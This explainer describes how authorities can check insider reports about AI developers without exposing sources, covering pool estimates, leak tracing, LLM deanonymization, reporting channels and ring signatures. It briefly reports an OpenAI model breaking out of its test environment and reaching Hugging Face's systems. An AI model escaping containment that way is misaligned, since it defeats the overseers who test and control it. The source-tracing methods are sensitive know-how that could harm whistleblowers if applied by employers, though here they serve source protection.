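# Verifying confidential insider reports about AI developers without exposing sources

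## What confidential insider reports are and why checking them can expose their sources

Insider reports about AI developers are accounts of rule-breaking or hidden danger that someone with inside knowledge (the source) gives to an outside body with the power to act on them (the authority). The source is usually an employee, a contractor, or a tester from an outside firm that evaluates the developer's models. The authority may be a regulator, a prosecutor or a committee of legislators. It must first find out whether the report is true, and most ways of checking involve the developer, because the developer holds the documents and employs the witnesses.

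The details that make a report possible to check can also identify its source. A vague report, for example that a company cuts corners on safety testing, puts nobody at much risk but gives the authority almost nothing to check. A precise one includes the test, the date, the result and the manager who overruled it, and often few people knew those facts. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine internal evaluation reveals that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company releases the model with weak safeguards and misrepresents the test results in public, and an employee reports this in confidence to a government agency. Suppose that eleven people saw the results and four of them objected to the release. If the agency now asks the company for "the cyber evaluation of 3 March", the company can guess that one of the eleven talked,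 and it will probably investigate the four who objected first.

The candidate pool (the people whom the developer could reasonably suspect) may be smaller than eleven when a report concerns the work of a small team. Former employees described a safety organisation of two or three people at X and xAI for most of 2025, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders. The Mission Alignment team that OpenAI dissolved in February 2026 had seven members.

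The developer also knows things that the authority doesn't, such as who opened the file and who argued in the meeting. In February 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared their text with internal communications to work out who had had access to the leaked information. AIWI notes that this account relies on a single anonymous source. The account concerns leaks to the press, but the same method would work just as well with a detailed letter from a regulator.

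### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is confidential when the authority knows who made it and must keep the name secret, and anonymous when even the authority does not know. People often use the two words interchangeably, but Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a best-practice guide to drafting such laws, treat them as separate requirements. They say an authority needs both systems that keep a known identity secret and a way for people to report without giving their identity.

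With a confidential report, the authority can call the source, confirm that she works where she claims to work, and ask her which questions would reveal her identity. But the authority's staff could also leak her name. An anonymous report removes that danger but makes it harder for the authority to judge whether the sender was in a position to know.

A source who is anonymous to the authority may still be identifiable to the developer. An official who does not know who wrote a report may quote a phrase from it that the writer's manager recognises at once. Without the source's help, the official may not know that the phrase could identify them.

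### What protects a source

Secrecy of identity means that the authority's staff must not disclose who made the report. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 extends this duty to any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the source's identity. Legal protection against retaliation gives the source a claim against her employer. If the developer sacks or demotes her for reporting, she can ask a court or an agency for her job back or for compensation. The remaining protection is a practical one, that the developer cannot work out who spoke, even with everything it knows about its own staff.

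An authority can keep a source's name secret and still expose the source with one badly chosen question or document. In the 1970s, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche identified Stanley Adams as a source after the European Commission gave it copies of papers he had supplied.

Lawmakers have put most of their effort into legal protection, but secrecy would probably still matter under a strong law. A source can bring a retaliation claim only after the harm, and then has to prove it. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who argue for stronger law in the opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection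 Right On Its First Try*, comment that almost no one can prove that this firing was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation either.

Better-drafted laws can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Ganz and Koch recommend that the source should only have to show that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer would then have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Ganz and Koch also recommend that the law presume retaliation when the employer acts within 90 days of the report, as California's SB 497 does. That presumption would not help a source whom the company sidelines over the following year.

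Sources also risk losing income, visas and future work. Self-reported data cited by Ganz and Koch put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention equity, which makes up roughly $245,000 to $320,000 of that pay, although case law makes recovery likely. Many AI staff in the United States are foreign citizens who can lose their visas if they are fired, and with them the practical ability to stay and fight the case. Beri and Baker (2026) point out in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the industry is also small and sociable. A judgment against one employer does not stop others from ignoring the source's job applications.

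Secrecy and legal protection against retaliation can work against each other. To bring a retaliation claim, a source normally has to acknowledge making the report and produce evidence that the employer knew or suspected she had made it. A source who relied on secrecy and then lost her job for unstated reasons therefore has to give up that secrecy to use the law. Beri and Baker note that some whistleblowers may instead go public early, because retaliation against a known whistleblower is easier to see and employers may hesitate. Going public requires a willingness to become a public figure and doesn't help a source who wants to keep working at the company.

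Developers can also misidentify the source. If five people could have made the report and the company punishes the wrong one, a law that protects only people who made a report may not cover that person. Ganz and Koch want statutes to protect anyone the employer perceives as a whistleblower.

### Who can receive reports about AI developers

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, has a dedicated reporting tool. According to the Commission, anyone with a professional connection to a provider the Office oversees can use the tool in any EU language, and can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

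The Commission opened the tool in November 2025, but Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive's protection to reports of breaches of the Act only from 2 August 2026. Earlier reports were protected only if they also concerned a field the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

The Directive works through the national laws and courts of the member states, which seriously limits its reach because many of the leading developers' researchers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the AI Office's inbox, but if her employer then fires her, she probably has no claim that an EU court would hear or a US court would enforce. She therefore depends on the AI Office keeping her identity secret and on her employer not guessing it.

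California's SB 53 governs companies that train the most capable models. Since 1 January 2026 it has barred them from retaliating against covered employees who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior at the company, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The report must concern either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which the statute defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The state's Office of Emergency Services also takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the ban on retaliation does not list that office as a recipient.

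SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes contractors and outside evaluators. A developer that learns a report qualified for protection under SB 53 can therefore infer that the source works in a small part of the company. California's general whistleblower statute covers other employees, but it protects only disclosures about violations of law, as Bullock and Arnold explain.

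Of the bodies that receive insider reports, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has the longest record. It has no mandate over AI safety as such, but it can act when a company misleads investors. It has already charged two investment advisers over false claims about their use of AI, and both cases settled. The same rules could apply to a developer that told investors its model had passed safety tests when it had failed them. The Dodd-Frank Act prohibits retaliation against people who report to the SEC and entitles successful whistleblowers to 10–30% of the money the agency collects. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips and complaints in the financial year 2024 and made awards to 47 whistleblowers. That ratio understates the share of useful tips, because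 awards come long after the tip and only when it leads to a large enough sanction.

Legislators can also receive reports, and they are likely to receive more of them. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies. But legislators usually rely on public letters, hearings and subpoenas, which are poorly suited to protecting a secret source. Restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements also deter AI staff from approaching the federal government, including Congress, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

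The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, is the main federal attempt to close the gaps in whistleblower protection, but it is not law. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also void contracts that waive this right. Leaks to journalists or campaign groups would stay unprotected.

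In July 2026 an OpenAI model under evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether any current law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told a government body.

Grassley tried to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors. Another newer proposal, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Congress had not passed the defence bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The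 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

### How often sources suffer retaliation, and how often they stay anonymous

Nobody has good figures on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The closest thing to a systematic study is Beri and Baker's review of 30 cases, drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and one on Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers. The figure is a range because 17 of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation, but the public record is unclear for a few more. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four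 people received death threats.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four obtained it at first, but Chelsea Manning, who had leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who had leaked to The Intercept, later lost it. Beri and Baker sampled famous cases, and a source who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous, so the 13% is not a reliable estimate of the share of whistleblowers who want to stay hidden. They acknowledge this, and also that the sample contains only reports that succeeded. The retaliation rate may be off for similar reasons, since a whistleblower who is sacked is more newsworthy than one who suffers no retaliation. All four who sought anonymity passed material to journalists or to WikiLeaks, so the sample includes no case of an authority trying to protect an anonymous source while checking the report.

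In the same study, half of the 30 made their first report internally. This finding is less well known but may matter more in practice, because a source who has already complained to her manager is an obvious suspect, however carefully the authority phrases its questions.

AIWI lists 30 anonymous cases in AI from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of which concerned safety. AIWI selected the cases, so the figure can't be used to estimate a rate. Most of the insiders went to the press rather than to an authority. Some entries fit that description only loosely. For example, one concerns subpoenas that OpenAI sent to non-profit critics, several of whom spoke under their own names.

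How much a report exposes its source depends on the kind of fact it contains. An anonymous Meta employee was the source for an August 2025 Reuters story about a 200-page internal policy that allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. Many people must have seen the policy, since the company's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had all approved it, and its text could be checked without anyone vouching for the source. The tester in Bullock and Arnold's example, who has one evaluation result that a handful of colleagues saw, has neither advantage.

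## Estimating how many people could have made the report

The authority can roughly estimate this exposure before it contacts anyone. It lists the facts in the report, works out who had access to each one, and counts the people who had access to all of them. It then estimates which of those people the developer would suspect first.

### Counting the people who knew

In an example with made-up figures, a developer has 4,000 staff. A source reports that a model failed a safety evaluation, that a manager decided in a meeting to release it anyway, and that a memo gave a particular reason for the decision. She thinks 140 people could open the evaluation results. The minutes of the meeting went to 55 people, 31 of whom could also open the results. The memo went to 20 people, 9 of whom had also received the minutes and could open the results.

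| Fact added | People who still fit | Total identity given away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 0 bits |
| The evaluation result | 140 | 4.8 bits |
| The decision in the meeting | 31 | 7.0 bits |
| The reason in the memo | 9 | 8.8 bits |

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possible sources. Narrowing 4,000 people to one takes about 12 halvings (log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12.0), so about 12 bits are enough to identify any employee. The three facts together provide 8.8 bits, so the developer needs only 3.2 more to identify the source.

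Counting in bits lets the authority compare how much different details narrow the pool of possible sources. Mentioning the memo here reveals 1.8 bits, and leaving it out would return the pool to 31 people. How much a detail narrows the pool depends on what else the developer has seen. If the memo had gone to exactly the same 31 people, mentioning it would not have narrowed the pool.

The developer can narrow the pool of possible sources using only the facts that reach it. The authority should therefore estimate the pool once for the whole report, since all of it may come out in a leak or a court case, and again for each question it considers asking. A question about the evaluation alone leaves 140 people, while one that also mentions the memo may leave fewer than 20.

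The access lists are the weak point of the method, because the developer has the logs and the authority usually has only the source's guess about who had access. The number of people who opened a file can also be much smaller than the number who could have, with perhaps 140 people having access to the results and only 25 looking at them. The developer can check who looked, so the authority should work with the lower figure. If the report is anonymous and the authority cannot reach the sender, it has to guess from what it knows about the size of the team.

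The intersection can also miss the source. Someone without access may have heard about the result over lunch, or two colleagues may have pooled what they knew. The developer's logs would then point to nine people who had no part in the report.

Outsiders belong in the count too. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that they may get model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. If OpenAI has shown a fact to all four assessors, more people could have reported it. But one of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months, and a report about something only that team had found could have come from only about six people.

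### Who the developer would suspect first

One of the nine people in the example is a likelier suspect than the others because she had already complained internally about the release. Suppose the developer thinks this makes her six times as likely as a colleague to have gone to an authority. She also opened the memo the evening before the report arrived, which doubles the figure to twelve. If she has a weight of 12 and the other eight people have a weight of 1 each, the total is 20. Her share of the suspicion is 12/20, or 60%, and each of the others has 5%.

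The effective pool is the number of equally suspected people who would leave the developer as uncertain as it is now. The authority calculates it by multiplying each person's share by log₂(1/share), adding up the results, and raising 2 to that sum. The woman who complained contributes 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 bits, and the other eight together contribute 8 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 1.73 bits. The sum is 2.17 bits, and 2^2.17 is about 4.5, so the list of nine is equivalent to four or five equally suspected people.

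The weights are judgements, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. The effective pool would be 7.0 if the complaint and the timing made her only five times as likely as a colleague to have made the report, and 2.6 if they made her thirty times as likely.

The effective pool is also a kind of average, so it can hide the source's own share of the suspicion. That share matters most to the source, because a company can move somebody off a project without proof. If the woman who complained made the report, the developer's first guess is right. If one of the others made it, that person carries 5% of the suspicion and an innocent colleague carries 60%. An authority that knows its source should look at that person's share first. If the report is anonymous, the authority should plan for the worse case, in which the developer's first guess is right.

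Earlier complaints deserve heavy weight because they are so common. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had first reported internally. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). If a regulator had later asked OpenAI about monitoring during tests, those executives would probably have thought of these two employees first, even if someone else had made the report.

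AI developers can easily find evidence of motive, because many of their staff criticise the industry in public. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a guess by Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, that the 1,386 people who had signed a petition for slower AI development made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. If she is right, a random group of nine employees would contain about one signatory, and a developer might well investigate that person first. Signing is weak evidence that someone made the report, since hardly any signatories will ever report anything to an authority and people who did not sign can do so too. But the authority still has to estimate whom the developer will suspect.

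### Traces that identify a source

The content of a report usually reveals the most about who the source is, sometimes through what it leaves out. If a report describes a meeting of six people and records what five of them said, the source is probably the sixth. A figure that appeared only in the second draft of a document suggests that the source is one of the people who read that draft.

Logs turn such clues into lists of names. Document systems can record who opened, downloaded, searched for or printed a file, and door systems record who was in the building. Someone who opened a file unrelated to her work stands out, even in a long list.

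If the company marks copies by giving each recipient a slightly different text, it does not need a log of who read what. The differences can be in the spacing, the choice of a synonym, or the last digit of a number. Twelve places with two variants each are enough for 4,096 different copies, which would cover every employee in the example. Five places would be enough for the 20 recipients of the memo. Retyping a document removes marks in the spacing but not in the words or numbers. An authority that paraphrases the text but keeps a figure to one decimal place may still reproduce the mark. Companies can also plant a false detail and wait to see who repeats it, and that detail makes the report harder to judge.

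A text document's metadata can include its author's user name and the time of each edit, and a photograph's can include the camera model, the time and sometimes the location. Copying the words into a new file removes this metadata but leaves any identifying marks in the wording.

A developer can use timing to narrow the list of people who could have made a report. The source must have written it between the date of the most recent fact in it and the date the authority's first question arrived. The developer can check who opened the file, objected, or asked for a private meeting in that period. The authority can lengthen the period by waiting to ask its first question, if the danger allows a delay.

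### Identifying an author from text

Style and content can also link a text to its author, and language models have made the comparison cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the online forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338, or 67%. When it gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

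In a second test, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named two more whose profiles did not fit the transcripts. Nobody had a list of the right answers, so the researchers judged the matches by hand, and they say the true rate is uncertain.

They also built a method in separate steps to find out where the gain came from. A language model first extracts details such as interests, background and writing style from a person's posts. A search then produces a shortlist of similar profiles, a model compares the shortlisted candidates, and a last step discards low-confidence matches. With a threshold at which 99% of the matches were correct, this linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile. An older method without language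 models linked 0.1%, and the new one without the comparison step linked 4.4%. At the same threshold, the full method linked only 2.8% of users across film discussion groups on Reddit.

None of these figures is the chance that a developer would identify a source from a report. The people in the main test had linked to their real profiles and had presumably not tried to hide. The agent also had a long history of posts to work from, while a report may be two pages long. On the other hand, the agent had to search the whole web, while a developer with nine suspects only has to compare the report with years of messages from each of them. Lermen and colleagues point out that a larger set of candidates makes the task harder. I infer that the small pools that matter here make it easier, so a source's original wording is a real risk.

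### The Reality Winner case

In May 2017, a journalist's attempt to verify a leaked document helped a US government agency find the person who had sent it. The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) confirms that the news site had received a top-secret National Security Agency (NSA) document and did not know who had sent it. Two affidavits by FBI agent Justin Garrick describe how the agency traced the document to Reality Winner, a contractor at a government facility in Georgia.

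According to Garrick's *Application for a Search Warrant* (2017), Winner searched the agency's classified system on 9 May, found a four-day-old intelligence report, and printed it. She then mailed it to the site. On 24 May a reporter there sent photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and asked whether they were real. He also told the contractor that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. The contractor thought the pages were fake, but on 1 June he told the agency about the exchange.

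By then the site had already contacted the agency, on 30 May, about its upcoming story and given it a copy of the document. The agency noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. It therefore checked who had printed the report and found six people (Garrick 2017, *Criminal Complaint*). A search of their desk computers showed that only Winner had exchanged emails with the site. On 3 June, Garrick spoke to her at her home and she admitted sending the document.

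Winner had written the emails from a personal account in March, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and they had nothing to do with the leak. Such an email would have meant little among thousands of employees, but it was enough to single her out among six suspects. The leaked report was also the only intelligence report she had printed that month, and it was unrelated to her job.

From the contents alone, the agency would have had to consider everyone who had opened the report. Creases in the copy showed that it had been printed, so the agency could start with the shorter list of people who had printed it. Many colour printers also add faint dots that encode the printer and the time, but Garrick's arrest affidavit does not mention them, and the print log would have been enough. Publication on 5 June would probably have set off the same search, so the attempt at verification may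 only have brought Winner's arrest forward. The Intercept called the FBI's claims unproven at the time, but Winner pleaded guilty the following year.

### How AI developers restrict and trace information

A developer can make the candidate pool small in advance by limiting who knows about each project. The Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported in July 2025 that the company had done this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees can open only the projects for which they have specific clearance, a practice The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* calls "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, project members could discuss it only with colleagues who also had clearance. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds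 that the system isolates even senior staff from one another.

OpenAI reportedly tightened these rules to protect its technology after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied from its models. The list of people with clearance for a project also gives the developer a list of possible sources for any report about that project. It may be only a few dozen names long, and the developer doesn't have to reconstruct it from logs.

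Limits on outside evaluators' access have a similar effect. Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give staff of METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models, access to its systems much like that of its own employees. The company excluded some categories of information, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. A report about an architecture would therefore be more likely to come from Anthropic's staff than from METR's.

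OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaked news stories, and this tool can automate the first steps of the pool calculation. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* says it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A language model can match meaning as well as exact words, so rewording a passage probably protects a source less against this kind of search than against an ordinary text search.

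### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff after investigating a leak to the press. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that the company's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI told employees it was looking for the source. Its security team questioned several people, including Wang and the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

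Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

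A leak investigation would understandably reach these people early because they had a motive, knew the subject and talked to outsiders, but none of this is evidence that they leaked anything. Korbak and Balesni had argued inside the company against designs that hide a model's reasoning, which was the subject of the leaked story. Balesni had also posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal on that subject in a Slack channel with two dozen staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that inquiry.

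OpenAI says it did not fire the three for raising safety concerns. In a statement that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in a public letter. It has not specified the violations. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

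The three dispute this, and each reports a different explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying he heard he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property and calls the firing pretextual.

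Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's inbox. According to her account in Financial Express, the company gave her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. All three deny leaking to The Information, and Greenblatt denies giving it confidential information.

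Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it is keeping private, as employers often do, but in its statement it did not accuse any of the three of giving The Information its story. A search for one leak can evidently lead to dismissals for other conduct discovered along the way, so everyone in a candidate pool is at some risk, including people who never contacted an authority. Precautions can also attract suspicion. Korbak and Balesni say that OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages as a reason for firing them, and Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley.

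Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October and requested answers by 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else who had raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies.

OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner disputes the accusation, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

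In their letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak says former colleagues have said they are now afraid to talk to third parties. If many stop, the few who continue will stand out more in the next investigation.

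## Receiving the report and confirming that the sender is an insider

Before assessing whether an allegation is true, an authority can check whether later messages come from the same person as the first, whether that person works or has worked at the developer, and whether the attached documents are genuine. A source can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a stranger with a forged memo can answer messages from the same mailbox for months. An engineer who proves she works at the developer can still be wrong about a meeting she did not attend, and a genuine memo can contain a false reason for releasing a model if the manager who wrote it was mistaken or lying.

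AI has made forgery a bigger worry. In the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Sandrine Rigaud of the network says that people can now fake "hacked" evidence more easily and convincingly. But an authority's staff can leak whatever it learns about a source, and a court can order the authority to hand that information over. Nora Trapp, who describes tools that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built for whistleblowers in 2025, says a journalist should verify just enough of a source's identity to have confidence in the complaint, because the journalist might receive a subpoena. The same advice suits an authority, whose files often end up in court.

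How much evidence the authority needs that the source is an insider depends on what it plans to do next. If the source has described where to find proof, and the authority can get that proof on an independent ground, it hardly needs to know who wrote the report. It needs much more evidence if it would have to act on the source's word. If the report is confidential, an official can simply look at the source's contract, badge or payslip on a video call and keep no copy. Anonymous sources are harder to check, and most of the methods below are for them.

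### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office can use its tool to tell that the same person is writing again, because the source answers the Office's questions through the secure inbox, where she can also send supporting documents and follow the report's progress. Inboxes of this kind usually require a case number and a password, so the Office knows only that whoever logs in has both.

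If the source loses the login to her inbox, the Office can no longer reach her. If her employer finds the login on her phone, it can read the exchange and write to the Office in her place. OpenAI asked three of its researchers to unlock their personal phones during its leak investigation, so a source would be wise to keep the login somewhere other than her phone. If the developer later dismisses her, she may have to prove that she made the report, and access to the inbox is good evidence.

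*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists the deadlines. The Office must confirm receipt within seven working days, say within fourteen working days whether it has the power to handle the case, and report what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Office can act sooner, but a source who warns that a company is about to release a dangerous model may hear nothing of substance until after the release.

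The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act is open to employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission's FAQ adds former employees, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The Commission's page on the tool does not mention any check that senders belong to these groups. The AI Office probably has to take the sender's word for it at first, then ask for more information through the tool's inbox.

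The Office has also published a confidentiality policy. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the Office needs the source's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. The consent rule gives the source a chance to point out details that would identify her. AIWI calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify the protections in practice. AIWI helped draft the policies, so it is not entirely independent.

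A source can lose her anonymity by choosing the wrong form, because the AI Office runs two other channels that both require a name. One is a general complaints tool, whose users must give identification and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page. It does not cover breaches of the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer who used it to report a skipped safety evaluation would give her name to a channel that can't deal with her report.

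The other channel is for companies that build products on someone else's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data from this channel for ten years after it closes the file, and that the accused company can see the file when it defends itself. A start-up that complained about its model supplier would have to expect the supplier to learn its name.

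The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the whistleblower tool has received, how many were anonymous, or how often the Office met its deadlines. So far, the only evidence that the tool protects sources is its design and the Office's promises.

The tool also can't hide a visit from an employer who monitors the source's laptop. In a guide to the Whistleblower Directive for AI staff, Koivula and Koch advise using personal devices and non-work accounts. They add that photographing a work screen with a personal device that has its Wi-Fi off is generally safer than taking a screenshot, which the employer might detect.

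*A Secure Submission System for Online Whistleblowing Platforms* (2013) describes AdLeaks, a system designed to hide even the act of submitting a report. AdLeaks would place adverts on ordinary websites, and code in the adverts would make every reader's browser send an encrypted zero to the platform. A source's browser would send a piece of her encrypted report instead, and someone watching the whole network could not tell the two apart. The platform would still have no evidence that the sender was an insider.

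### Lawyers as go-betweens

The SEC lets a source stay anonymous and remain eligible for an award if a lawyer reports on her behalf. She completes the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury, and gives it to the lawyer. The lawyer checks her identity, reviews the form, certifies to the SEC that he has done both, and submits the information without her name. She also agrees in advance that he will hand over the signed original within seven days if the SEC suspects deliberate false statements and asks for the form. Before the SEC pays an award, she has to tell it who she is.

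The SEC must take the lawyer's word that he knows who his client is, but the lawyer could lose his licence for lying. Unlike an inbox, he can also show each of the SEC's questions to his client, ask what the answer would reveal, and reword the answer. He is less useful for judging the substance of the report, since few employment lawyers can tell a serious evaluation failure from a routine one. AIWI offers to supplement lawyers' legal knowledge with its AI expertise.

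According to AIWI, staff in the United States who report to the EU AI Office may also be able to get SEC protection if their information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. SEC protection requires a separate procedure, and AIWI advises them to see a lawyer before they submit anything.

### Non-profit intermediaries

Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in tech companies and government, runs an encrypted online "safe" where a source can leave material anonymously, ask for a lawyer or a journalist, or wait until a colleague reports something similar. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that about 100 people had asked for support in the first year and that 55 employees had submitted information to a test version of the safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. These figures show some demand but don't measure how well Psst can tell insiders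 from impostors.

How much Psst learns about a source depends on what the source asks for. Someone who only leaves a document can remain unknown, while someone who wants a lawyer to represent her will normally have to tell that lawyer who she is. If Psst passes a report to an authority, the authority has to trust that Psst checked the sender properly, because it can't repeat the check without learning more about her.

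AIWI's Third Opinion is for people who are not yet sure they have anything to report. Koivula and Koch explain that an insider sends in a question anonymously and without confidential information. AIWI and the insider then put together a panel of experts, who discuss the question with her in an anonymous exchange. If she asks whether a company should release a model after it fails a certain type of test, the experts can say whether that would worry them, but they don't know whether it happened. AIWI does not need to know where she works, and the panel's opinion does not help an authority that later receives it confirm that she is an insider.

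She still needs to choose the experts carefully, because the industry is small and a panel member may be a former colleague who recognises the problem or her writing style.

An intermediary can also face legal demands for information. OpenAI has already sent subpoenas to non-profit critics. A court could order an organisation to disclose what it holds, subject to any legal privilege, but the organisation can't disclose a source's name if it never learned it. Koivula and Koch point out that the Whistleblower Directive protects individuals who help a source, but not support organisations themselves.

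### Ring signatures

A source can use a ring signature to prove that someone on a list signed a message, without revealing who. The cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced the method in 2001, and their example was a cabinet member who wants to leak to a journalist.

Each person on the list has a public key and a secret key. Anyone can use the public key to turn one number into another, but only the holder of the secret key can work backwards from the result. In a toy version with three colleagues, the public calculation is to cube a number, divide by the person's public key, and keep the remainder. The public keys are 33 for Ana, 55 for Ben and 51 for Cho. Ana signs a report as follows:

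1. Her software computes a number from the text of the report, say 25. The three people's results must add up to this number.
2. It picks random numbers for her colleagues, 2 for Ben and 4 for Cho. The public calculation turns these into 8 and 13.
3. Ana's own result therefore has to be 25 − 8 − 13 = 4.
4. With her secret key, she finds the number that produces 4. It is 16, because 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 33.
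5. She sends the report with the three public keys and the numbers 16, 2 and 4.

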